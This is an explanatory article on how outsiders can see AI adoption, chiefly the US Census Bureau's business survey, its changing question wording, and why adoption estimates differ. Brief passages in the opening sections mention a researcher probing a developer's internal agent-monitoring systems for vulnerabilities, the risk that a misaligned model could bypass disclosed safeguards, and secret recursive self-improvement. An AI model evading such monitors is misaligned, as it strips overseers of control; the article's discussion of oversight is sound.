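# Public visibility of enterprise AI adoption and AI research automation

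## What it means to see where AI is used

The public visibility of AI adoption is the extent to which outsiders can find out whether an organisation uses artificial intelligence, for what work, and how much. An outsider here is anyone the organisation does not employ, such as a member of the public, a researcher, a regulator, or an evaluator to whom a company has given access. Economists want this information to judge how AI affects productivity and employment, whether the heavy investment in it can last, and which sectors it will disrupt. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, treats these three questions as the most pressing. Regulators have a further reason to want the information, since some uses of AI carry risks for people who have no part in them. No central register exists, so outsiders rely on surveys, payment records, company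 publications, legal filings, a few inspections and occasional accidents.

### Three things to observe

The most familiar kind of AI use is in ordinary firms. An accountant drafts letters with a chatbot, or a retailer connects its customer-service software to a language model through an API, an interface that lets a firm's software send requests to a developer's model. Some firms also hand work to agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with limited human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions in its glossary that agents can create files, take actions on the web and delegate tasks to other agents. In most of these cases the firm did not make the model it uses, so both the firm and its supplier hold some record of the use. But when a firm downloads a freely available model and runs it on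 its own machines, only the firm knows about the use.

Internal use at frontier developers is harder to see. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Internal use is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases that model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately departs from that definition and counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. If a developer's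 engineers write most of their code with a model that anyone can buy, that use counts as internal deployment only under the second definition.

When an AI developer uses its own system internally, no supplier or customer holds a second record of that use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast this with released systems, which outsiders learn about from users' reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors, regardless of what the developer discloses. Outsiders have none of these sources for a system used only internally. They may never have tried it, because developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

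AI research automation is one kind of internal use, in which AI systems do the work of designing, building and testing new AI systems. A company lawyer who summarises a contract with the firm's own model is using AI internally but not automating research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over anything from a small part of one stage to all four stages entirely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, uses a broader definition. It counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, including the design of better hardware, and does not try to separate helping a researcher from replacing one.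 Two careful observers using these different definitions could therefore disagree about how automated the same laboratory is.

This kind of use gets special attention because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Workshop participants broadly agreed that a rapid, compounding version of this is possible, but disagreed widely about how likely it is. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

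### How many, how much, and to what effect

An adoption rate is the share of firms, or of workers, that report or show any use of AI in a stated period. Intensity of use is how much adopters use it, measured in hours, spending, tasks or agents. The two can differ widely. In one survey of American workers that Allen cites, about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

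Higher adoption can coincide with less intensive use. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms using OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, found that larger firms are more likely to adopt the product but that, among adopters, use per employee falls as firm size increases. The study measured intensity in two ways. Weekly active users per employee measures how widely use has spread through a workforce, while output tokens per employee (tokens are the fragments of words that a model produces) measures the volume of work. A single engineer running many agents could raise output tokens per employee without changing weekly active users per employee.

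Neither measure captures the effects of using AI. In a spring 2026 McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function, and 37% credited AI with some positive impact on earnings. Benaich (2026), an investor in the field, points out in the comparison *AI adoption in 2026* that the 37% is a reported outcome, not a causal estimate of what earnings would have been without AI. The same caution applies to *How Organizations Use AI*, which found the heaviest users among firms with stronger financial results per employee. AI may have improved those firms' results, or firms with stronger results may buy more AI.

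Even a simple adoption rate is ambiguous unless readers know what it counts. Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 10 employees each and do not use AI, while the tenth has 910 employees and uses it. The adoption rate is 10% if it counts firms, but 91% if it counts employees who work at firms that use AI.

- Counting each firm once, 1 in 10 has adopted AI: a rate of 10%.
- Counting each firm in proportion to its number of employees, 910 of 1,000 people work for an adopter: an employment-weighted rate of 91%.

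Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and neither gives the share of people who use AI. If only 200 of the large firm's staff ever open the tool, that share is 20%.

Employment in the real American economy is also concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and 56.2% of employment. Estimates of AI adoption in late 2025 ranged from about 18% of firms, in the Census Bureau's survey, to 78%, weighted by employment, in a survey of executives. Allen attributes a considerable part of that gap to firm size.

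Weighting firms by employment can also change how industries rank in AI use. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI and labour demand, compared two 2017 measures of AI use by sector with the share of firms using AI in 2025–26. The share of firms using AI in 2017 correlated strongly with the later share, at 0.89. The share of employment in AI-using firms correlated only weakly, at 0.32, because a few large companies in retail, transportation and manufacturing dominated that measure.

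### Ways of finding out

The oldest way to find out where AI is used is to ask firms and workers. A statistical office or research team chooses the question, but respondents decide what to disclose and may not know the answer. In late 2025, about 10 to 11% of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey did not know whether their business used AI, and earlier workplace surveys had found employees using AI tools without management's knowledge or approval. The results depend as much on the question as on who answers it. Surveys of workers found higher AI adoption in America than in Europe, while surveys of firms found the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the difference in the firm surveys to wording. The main European survey included uses such as marketing, while the main American one had mentioned only the production of goods and services.

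A company that processes other firms' spending can count how many of them bought an AI product in a given month without relying on anyone's memory. The company sees only its own customers' spending, and it controls the data and decides whether to publish them. Benaich notes that payment data can understate use, because a firm that relies on free tools looks like a non-user, and can also overstate it, because a firm that pays for subscriptions its staff rarely open looks like a user.

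Developers hold much more detailed records, because every request to a model they host passes through their systems. A usage report is a set of statistics that a developer publishes from those records about how customers use its models. The developer decides what to count, how to classify it and which results to release. It cannot see the work its customers do with a rival's model.

Governments can also compel disclosure. Legislators then decide what companies must report on, but the companies still write the reports. Kwon and Casper found that the laws on frontier developers in California and New York require summaries of the risks of internal use, but not the underlying test data, and give regulators no independent way to check the summaries.

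An inspector inside a company can check more, but usually needs the company's permission. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed risks from agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

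The remaining route is an incident, in which an agent does damage, a document leaks, or an employee speaks out. Whoever noticed then gains at least some control over the information. This is the only route that can work against a company's wishes, but it gives a skewed view. Kwon and Casper observe that incident reports capture failures and leave out the preceding normal operations, so a regulator has no baseline for judging what went wrong. Whistleblowers also have to recognise that something matters and accept a risk to their careers.

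### Who is looking

How much of a company's AI use is visible depends on who is looking. The public sees what companies publish, what journalists find and what official bodies release. Regulators may receive reports that nobody else can read. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. Legislators removed these assessments from public disclosure late in the bill's passage. The analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

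Evaluators admitted under contract can see information that the public, and perhaps the regulator, cannot. METR received non-public information about how the four companies used their models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Separately, METR reviewed Anthropic's published account of the risks of automated research, which relied heavily on unpublished internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had shown METR some of this evidence during other work, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but readers of the published version had only summaries. Evaluators get more detail than the regulator, but for a shorter period. METR's assessment of the four companies covered one month, whereas California's regulator receives thin summaries all year.

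### Why it matters, and the case for holding back

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen or narrow this gap, because AI systems produce far more code and experiments than people can easily review, but also leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a human researcher's. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without data from inside the companies. Kwon and Casper add that how a developer uses its best models internally affects which products the public later receives, and how soon.

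Outsiders can also find faults that insiders have missed. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The same researchers also discuss the drawbacks of disclosure. If a developer reported how much of its computing power went to internal models, competitors might learn of a new training run well before any release, or might speed up their own automated research in response. A detailed description of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, bypass them. Disclosure can also bring bad publicity, which gives a company that must publish whatever it finds a reason not to look too hard. Measuring individuals raises privacy concerns, as with the software that Chan and colleagues propose for tracking how researchers spend their time. Charnock and colleagues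 did not estimate the burden of reporting, but they expect most of it to fall at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models.

Their remedy, which Toner and colleagues also offer as an option, is to disclose general information to the public and sensitive detail only to regulators or trusted evaluators. This addresses concerns about trade secrets and security reasonably well. But some of the workshop's participants worried about making disclosure mandatory, because companies had been willing to talk informally to government agencies, and a legal duty could put lawyers in charge of those conversations and tie them to indicators that soon go out of date.

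Two levels of reporting also do not guarantee that a report is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to the models will find a developer's account hard to verify, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. This argument holds only if someone eventually learns what happened, through an inspection, a whistleblower or an accident.

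## The US Census Bureau's survey of business AI use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI. The question is part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which also covers revenue, staff, hours and inventories. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses answered yes. By the start of November 2026 the figure was 25%, but the Bureau had changed the question twice, and the first change accounts for much of the rise.

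### How the survey works

The sample contains about 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau divides them into six panels of roughly 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the form every twelve weeks for a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) estimates that the form takes an average of about nine minutes to complete. The survey covers nonfarm businesses that have employees and receipts of at least $1,000.

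The AI question covers the previous two weeks. For example, businesses that answered between 5 and 18 October 2026 reported on 21 September to 4 October, and the Bureau published their answers on 22 October. Outsiders therefore learn the result less than three weeks after the period it describes. Some publications date a result by the end of that period and others by the end of collection, so the same figure can appear under two dates two weeks apart.

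Most businesses don't reply to the survey. When the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions in the winter of 2025–26, the response rate was around 10%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). About 117,000 businesses answered over the twelve weeks, or some 19,500 per survey. The Bureau weights the replies to represent all employer businesses, and the headline rate counts each firm once, whatever its size. Weighting can correct for a shortage of replies from, say, small restaurants, but not for restaurants that use AI being more or less likely to reply than those that don't.

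Sampling error also affects the results. In a simple random sample of 19,500 firms with a true rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.6 percentage points, and weighting widens it somewhat. For a group with only 1,000 replies, it would be about ±2.5 points. Changes in the published series are about this large. The national rate fell from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% in early February and was back at 18.9% a month later. In health care and social assistance, the rate went from 21.6% to 18.6% to 21.8% in three successive surveys, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker run by the health-care consultancy Kent Applied. It is very unlikely that one in seven of the sector's AI users stopped using AI and then resumed two weeks later.

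### Three versions of the question

The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" and gave examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. The economist Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025.

From 17 November 2025 the Bureau asked instead about use "in any of its business functions", with the same examples. The rate in the first survey with this wording was 17.3%. The old question had left out much office work. A furniture maker whose staff used a chatbot to write advertisements, but not to build furniture, had good reason to answer no before the change and yes afterwards. The jump from about 10% to 17.3% is therefore weak evidence of how many firms took up AI that autumn. Growth under the new wording was slower but steady, and the rate reached 24.6% in the two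 weeks to 4 October 2026.

Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that the term replaces artificial intelligence. The question still refers to any business function.

| Collection dates | What the Bureau asked about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
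| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

### Whether "Super Intelligence" changed the answers

The new name comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump issued at the end of September 2026. It directs every executive agency to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in its correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so officially the survey question covers the same technology as before. In the industry, however, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal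 agencies*. A shopkeeper who understood the word that way would answer no, even if the shop often used a chatbot. Government usage would not settle the meaning for them, since Giella found both terms side by side on pages of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

The Bureau changed the question's examples at the same time, from kinds of technology to business uses. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the software developer Willison (2026), reprints the full question, whose new examples include data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and pricing. A manager who doesn't know what natural language processing is may well recognise software that forecasts sales. The new examples could therefore have raised the number of yes answers while the new name lowered it, and the survey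 can't separate the two effects.

The combined effect on yes answers looks small. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey that used the word AI, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two that used the new term. But use was already rising, so a flat rate could hide a drop caused by the new wording. A better test is to compare each panel of firms with its own result twelve weeks earlier. The first two panels to get the new wording had last answered when the question still said AI. The first rose from 21.8% to 24.2%, a gain of 2.4 points, and the second gained 2.6 points. The four panels before them, which saw the word AI both times, gained between 2.1 and 3.2 points. These comparisons, calculated from Kent Applied's table, rule out a large effect but not one of about half a point, partly because different firms within a panel may reply each time.

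Uncertain answers may have risen more. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) put the share of businesses unsure whether they use AI at 13.9% after the change, up from 10 to 11% in late 2025. The article, from 3 December, notes that nobody has established a link to the new name. Its figure probably comes from an earlier survey than the results the Bureau published that day, which are recorded in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026), because the article went online shortly before the usual hour of release. If uncertainty did rise while the share of yes answers held steady, the share of firms answering no must have fallen. An odd phrase may have put off some of those firms, and the new examples may have made others wonder whether their software counts.

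### Which firms use AI

Large firms report AI use far more often than small ones, but firms with one to four employees report it slightly more often than those with five to nineteen. Willison calculated the rates below from the Bureau's files by averaging the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, the last to use the old name for AI.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
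| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use varies just as widely between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports spring 2026 rates of 39.7% in the information sector (which includes publishing, software and telecommunications), 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. Rates can also vary widely within a sector. In health care and social assistance, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

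The Bureau's statisticians also tested which changes between December 2025 and May 2026 were statistically significant. Use had grown among firms with at least 20 employees, but they found no significant change among smaller firms or in the information and finance sectors. Use may still have grown in those groups, because half a year of moderate growth can fall within the margin of error for a single sector or size class. The rate for the smallest firms rose from under 20% in the spring to an average of 23.3% by October.

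### What firms use it for

The Bureau has twice added a temporary set of questions, called the AI supplement, because a yes or no answer does not show what work is involved. The first supplement ran in the winter of 2023–24. The second ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 and covered 15 business functions, the tasks workers do with AI, changes firms had made in order to use it, and reasons for not using it. Bonney and colleagues analysed the answers in Census working paper CES-26-25.

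In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50 to 60%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. This helps explain why the rate had jumped when the Bureau stopped asking about the production of goods and services, because the old question left out or did not clearly include the functions where firms most often use AI.

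The supplement asked separately about workers' use of AI. Workers used AI for some of their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment, while only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI but the firm did not report using it in a business function. The true share must be higher, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it for their tasks. An example would be a retailer that uses AI only in its pricing software. The headline question can therefore miss AI use that employees begin on their own.

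Workers mostly used generative AI to write. Among firms that used it, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Tabarrok gives 13% for coding. About two thirds of firms using AI said it only helped employees with tasks they already did, without replacing tasks or creating new ones. About a tenth said AI had replaced tasks. It had usually replaced few, but the share of these firms reporting "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in the two years between the supplements.

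Few firms had reorganised around AI. Tabarrok reports that 64% of users had changed nothing about their business to use it, 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired people with AI skills. Asked about AI's effect on total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The figures had been almost the same two years earlier. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job losses if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in operating it. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks showed no such link after accounting for those two factors. These answers describe the winter of 2025–26, when fewer than one firm in five used AI, and the Bureau has published no third supplement to compare them with.

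### The chart that seemed to show a retreat

In September 2025 Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a chart of the Bureau's figures by firm size. The adoption rate for firms with more than 250 employees had peaked at just under 14% that summer and then fallen to about 12%. Sløk concluded that the data were "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies". The accompanying text, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, went further and described adoption as declining.

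News outlets reported the fall within days. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called it small and "perhaps temporary", but also took it as a sign that companies frustrated by poor returns were hesitating. Fortune (2025) reported that use by large firms had earlier risen steeply, from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.2% in the second quarter of 2025. Those appear to be the rates for firms of all sizes, since the rate for large firms was approaching 14% by then.

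Each point on Sløk's chart was an average of the latest six surveys. Averaging suits this survey because six consecutive surveys reach each panel exactly once, and it smooths out much of the fortnightly noise. But a low result stays in the average for twelve weeks. Voronoi, a data graphics site, reported a rate of only 9% for large firms in mid-August 2025, apparently from a single survey. When a survey at 9% replaces one at 14%, the six-survey average drops by five sixths of a percentage point. Two or three results like that would produce the whole fall in the chart and keep the line low into the autumn, even if the next surveys returned to normal.

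The likelihood of getting such a result by chance depends on how many large firms replied. If the true rate were 13%, the margin of error for one survey would be about 2 points either way with 1,000 replies and nearly 4 with 300. A reading of 9% falls just outside even the wider margin, so chance alone may not explain the dip. However, consecutive surveys go to different panels, so the large firms that answered in August were not the ones that answered in July, and the lower rate does not mean that any company had stopped using AI.

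Nobody can now check whether the line would have recovered, because a government shutdown interrupted the survey that autumn and the Bureau then changed the question. Willison redrew the chart a year later with a gap at that point. After the gap, the question covers any business function, and the average for firms with 250 or more employees rises from around 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% by October. These figures show no general retreat by large companies. A few may have cut back on AI in production in mid-2025 while expanding it in marketing or IT, which the old question would have recorded as a decline. Even so, the conclusion many readers drew in September 2025 that big companies were losing interest in AI was wrong within months.

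### How well firms predicted their own use

The Census Bureau also asks each business whether it expects to use AI in the next six months, which lets researchers compare forecasts with results. Highfill and Samuels did this for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They found that adoption at first fell short of expectations, then briefly exceeded them, and more recently has stayed close to them. The agency's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports that the average error was within 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries.

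An error of two percentage points is small when 20% of firms use AI but very large when only 4% do. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on the paper. The share started at 3.7%, so businesses expected it to rise above 4.6%, and it reached about 4.2%. The forecast was close in percentage points, but nearly half of the expected growth did not happen.

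Later forecasts were more accurate on either measure. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. In the fourth quarter of 2025 just over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did in the second quarter of 2026. That forecast was closer than assuming use would stay at that winter's 17 to 18%. Since then firms seem to have slightly underestimated their future use. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the share expecting to use AI within six months never rose above 23%, but by early November 25% were using it, though the question had been renamed by then. Firms in professional services and finance had already underestimated the growth in their own AI use by the spring.

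A forecast of total AI use can be accurate even if many firms are wrong about their own plans. If a hundred businesses plan to start using AI and don't, while a hundred others start without having planned to, the national forecast is still correct. Highfill and Samuels compare totals for industries and for the whole economy, so their results can't show how often individual businesses were correct. They add that firms may be learning to judge their own plans better, but that confirming this will require data from a longer period.

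To see whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI, the same paper compared the motives businesses gave for adopting it in 2016–2018 with later changes in their industries' output and productivity. The clearest match was that productivity grew faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Where firms had wanted to automate labour, the paper found no significant fall in labour's contribution to growth. Because the data were only for whole industries, the paper could not show whether the firms that adopted AI had met their goals.

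### What the answer leaves out

The survey counts a firm as a yes whether one person there asked a chatbot one question in the past two weeks or the firm runs thousands of agents continuously. The supplement gives some idea of intensity by counting functions and tasks, but a firm that uses AI in five functions may still use very little of it. In September 2026 the Bureau invited comments on proposed changes to the survey that would cover AI's economic effects in more detail, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

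The survey doesn't identify which AI system a firm uses. The Bureau listed voice recognition and machine learning among its examples of AI until October 2026, so a firm that answered yes may have been using an automated telephone menu or fraud filter it bought ten years earlier, or a model released the week before. Although the results appear quickly, they are therefore a poor guide to how fast firms take up new models.

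The person who fills in the survey for a firm with 5,000 employees cannot know whether the latest update to the firm's payroll software added AI. Respondents who realise that they don't know can say so. Others wrongly answer no in good faith, and the data doesn't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

The Bureau keeps individual replies confidential, which suits its purpose of describing the economy as a whole. As a result, the survey reveals almost nothing about a company that builds AI. If Anthropic or OpenAI received and returned the form, all of its internal AI use, including any research its models carry out, would add one yes to its sector's total, and outsiders would not know that the company had replied.

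## Why other estimates of business adoption differ so much

The Census Bureau's figure, about 18% of American firms at the end of 2025, is the lowest of several prominent estimates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI that winter. Ramp (2026), which provides corporate cards and bill payment, reports that 55.9% of its American business customers paid for AI in September 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found regular use at nearly nine in ten organisations. The estimates differ mostly because of who answered, what counted as use, and how the answers were weighted.

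| Estimate | Who answered or paid | What counted as use | Weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey, December 2025 | About 20,000 US businesses per survey | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Each firm once | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 5,000–6,000 US residents | Generative AI for one's job | Each worker once | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 1,032 US executives | Any of seven technologies, currently | By employment | 78% |
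| *Firm Data on AI*, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The same seven technologies | By employment, except in Australia | 69% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | By each country's share of world GDP | 89% |
| Ramp index, September 2026 | More than 85,000 US customers of Ramp | A payment for AI that month | Each customer once | 55.9% |

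### Firms, workers and executives in America

The first three estimates in the table come from Allen's comparison for the Federal Reserve. The Real-Time Population Survey asks people whether they use generative AI for their job, without specifying a time period. About 41% of workers said yes in November 2025, and 35% had used it at least once in the previous week.

In November 2025, executives answering the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty selected the types of AI their firms used from a list: text generation using large language models, visual content creation, data processing using machine learning, image processing using machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". A firm counted as a user if its executive selected any item, so one that used only robotics would qualify. By this measure, 78% of employees worked at firms that used AI, and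 54% worked at firms that used large language models to generate text.

Allen thinks the estimates probably differ mainly because of the choice of sample and unit of analysis. Firms with at least 250 employees supplied 27% of the answers in the executive survey but 2% in the Census Bureau's. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, that executives know more about their firms, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen does not estimate how much each factor contributes.

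### Executives in four countries

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in Britain, Germany and Australia about the same list of technologies. The adoption rates were 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The overall rate of 69% weights each country by the number of executives who replied, so it largely reflects Britain and Germany, which had about 2,500 replies each. It would have been higher if more American executives had replied, even with the same adoption rate in each country.

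Central banks run three of the four panels, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. Recruiters for the American and British panels telephone executives to confirm who they are, and the executives aren't paid to take part. This guards against impostors, who by one estimate can make up as much as 80% of the respondents in paid online surveys of such groups. Sales and employment growth in the American and British panels has also closely matched national growth for about a decade. That is good evidence that the panels represent the economy in general, but it doesn't show that their answers about AI are representative, because executives who agree to fill in a central bank's survey every month could have typical sales growth and still be unusually keen on new software.

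British estimates vary almost as widely as the American ones. The Office for National Statistics' Management and Expectations Survey found that 9% of firms used AI in 2023. Yotzov and colleagues also cite a survey in which 25% of firms had made specific investments in AI by 2024, and an Institute of Directors survey in which 49% of businesses used it in 2025. Some of the rise to 71% is real growth, since the British executive panel's figure rose to that level from 61% in early 2025, in under a year. But at that pace, adoption would not have risen from 9% in 2023 to 61% by early 2025. The official figure is also too old to be a good guide to adoption now.

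### From 18% to 69%, step by step

The American surveys and *Firm Data on AI* all collected responses within a few months of each other, so growth in adoption explains little of the gap between their estimates. The table below goes from the Census Bureau's 18% to the 69% in *Firm Data on AI*, changing one thing at a time where the published figures allow it.

| Step | Rate | Change in points | Basis |
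|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey, each firm counted once | 18% | | Data |
| Weight the same answers by employment | 32% | +14 | Data |
| Count firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 41% | +9 | Data |
| Switch to the US executive survey, language models only | 54% | +13 | Both rates are data; the cause of the difference is unknown |
| Add the other six items on the executives' list | 78% | +24 | Data on executives; assumes that Census respondents left these technologies out |
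| Average in Britain, Germany and Australia | 69% | −9 | Data |

The first two changes are the best supported, because both come from the same Census Bureau supplement and the same respondents. Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two American surveys of firms, which is substantial but much less than would be expected if firm size were the main cause. Data on the largest firms support the same conclusion. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the employment-weighted rate at 60 to 70% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Even these firms, the most likely to use AI, reported a lower rate to the Census Bureau than executives reported for the whole economy.

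The sample's mix of firm sizes also explains part of the difference. Counting each executive's answer once, without employment weights, gives 69.4%, which matches the four-country average only by coincidence. Applying the Census Bureau's autumn 2026 rates for each size class to the same mix of firms gives about 30%, compared with about 23% for the actual population of firms. The sample's larger share of big companies therefore adds roughly seven points, leaving a gap of nearly 40 points between 30% and 69.4%. This effect overlaps with employment weighting, so the two should not be added together.

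The 13-point gap reflects several differences between the surveys. If all the Census respondents who didn't know whether their firm used AI worked at firms that did, the unweighted rate would rise by 10 or 11 points, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for the employment-weighted rate. The time limit also matters, since asking workers about the previous week instead of use in general lowers their rate by between five and six points. The effect on a firm's answer should be smaller, because a firm can answer yes if only one employee used AI. Together, these differences could explain all 13 points, but no data show that they do. The executives may also have been eager to report AI use, which could explain some of the gap, but this has not been measured.

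The largest step assumes that Census respondents overlooked systems such as machine learning and robotics, and this is the weakest of the assumptions. The Census Bureau's examples of AI at the time already included machine learning, so firms using it should have answered yes. But a checklist probably reminds people of systems they would otherwise forget, and someone who would not think of a warehouse robot as AI may still tick "robotics". The unexplained gap is about 13 percentage points if Census respondents did overlook such systems, and 37 points (41% against 78%) if they counted them properly.

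### AI use that employers don't know about

Worker surveys can record AI use that employers don't know about. Allen's note cites workplace surveys by the Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024 that found a "non-trivial" amount of such use, but gives no percentage.

The other figures give a rough minimum for AI use at firms that don't report it. Firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI in a business function employed 32% of workers, but 41% of workers say they use generative AI. Even if everyone at the reporting firms used it, at least 9% of all workers would have to be using it at other firms, or 3% if only use in the previous week counts. The true share is surely higher, because not everyone at an adopting firm uses AI. If half did, users at the other firms would make up 25% of all workers, and more than a third of the workers at those firms. The figure of one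 half is an assumption, and the two surveys cover somewhat different groups, since the Census Bureau's leaves out government employees and self-employed people without staff.

Employers know about some of this use, since some firms in the Census Bureau's supplement reported it only as something their workers did. Firms where workers used AI employed 41% of workers, the same as the share of workers who reported using AI in the worker survey. Without hidden use, the two figures would match only if every employee of those firms used AI, which is very unlikely. Some employees must therefore be using it at firms whose respondents said that nobody did or didn't know.

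The executive survey is easier to reconcile with the worker survey. It finds that firms using language models employ 54% of workers, so the two surveys agree if about three quarters of those firms' staff use the tools. Allen concludes from the executives' high rates that hidden use is probably no longer a major cause of the differences between surveys. That is reasonable for the gap between workers and executives, but less convincing for the gap between workers and the Census Bureau's respondents, because those figures can only be reconciled if the respondents left at least some use unreported.

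### Counting payments instead of answers

Ramp's index measures adoption from purchase records rather than survey answers. Ramp's software extracts the text of receipts and bills that customers upload and identifies AI products by the seller's name and the items listed. A business counts as an adopter in any month when it paid for an AI product. Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the adoption rate rose to 56.8% in October.

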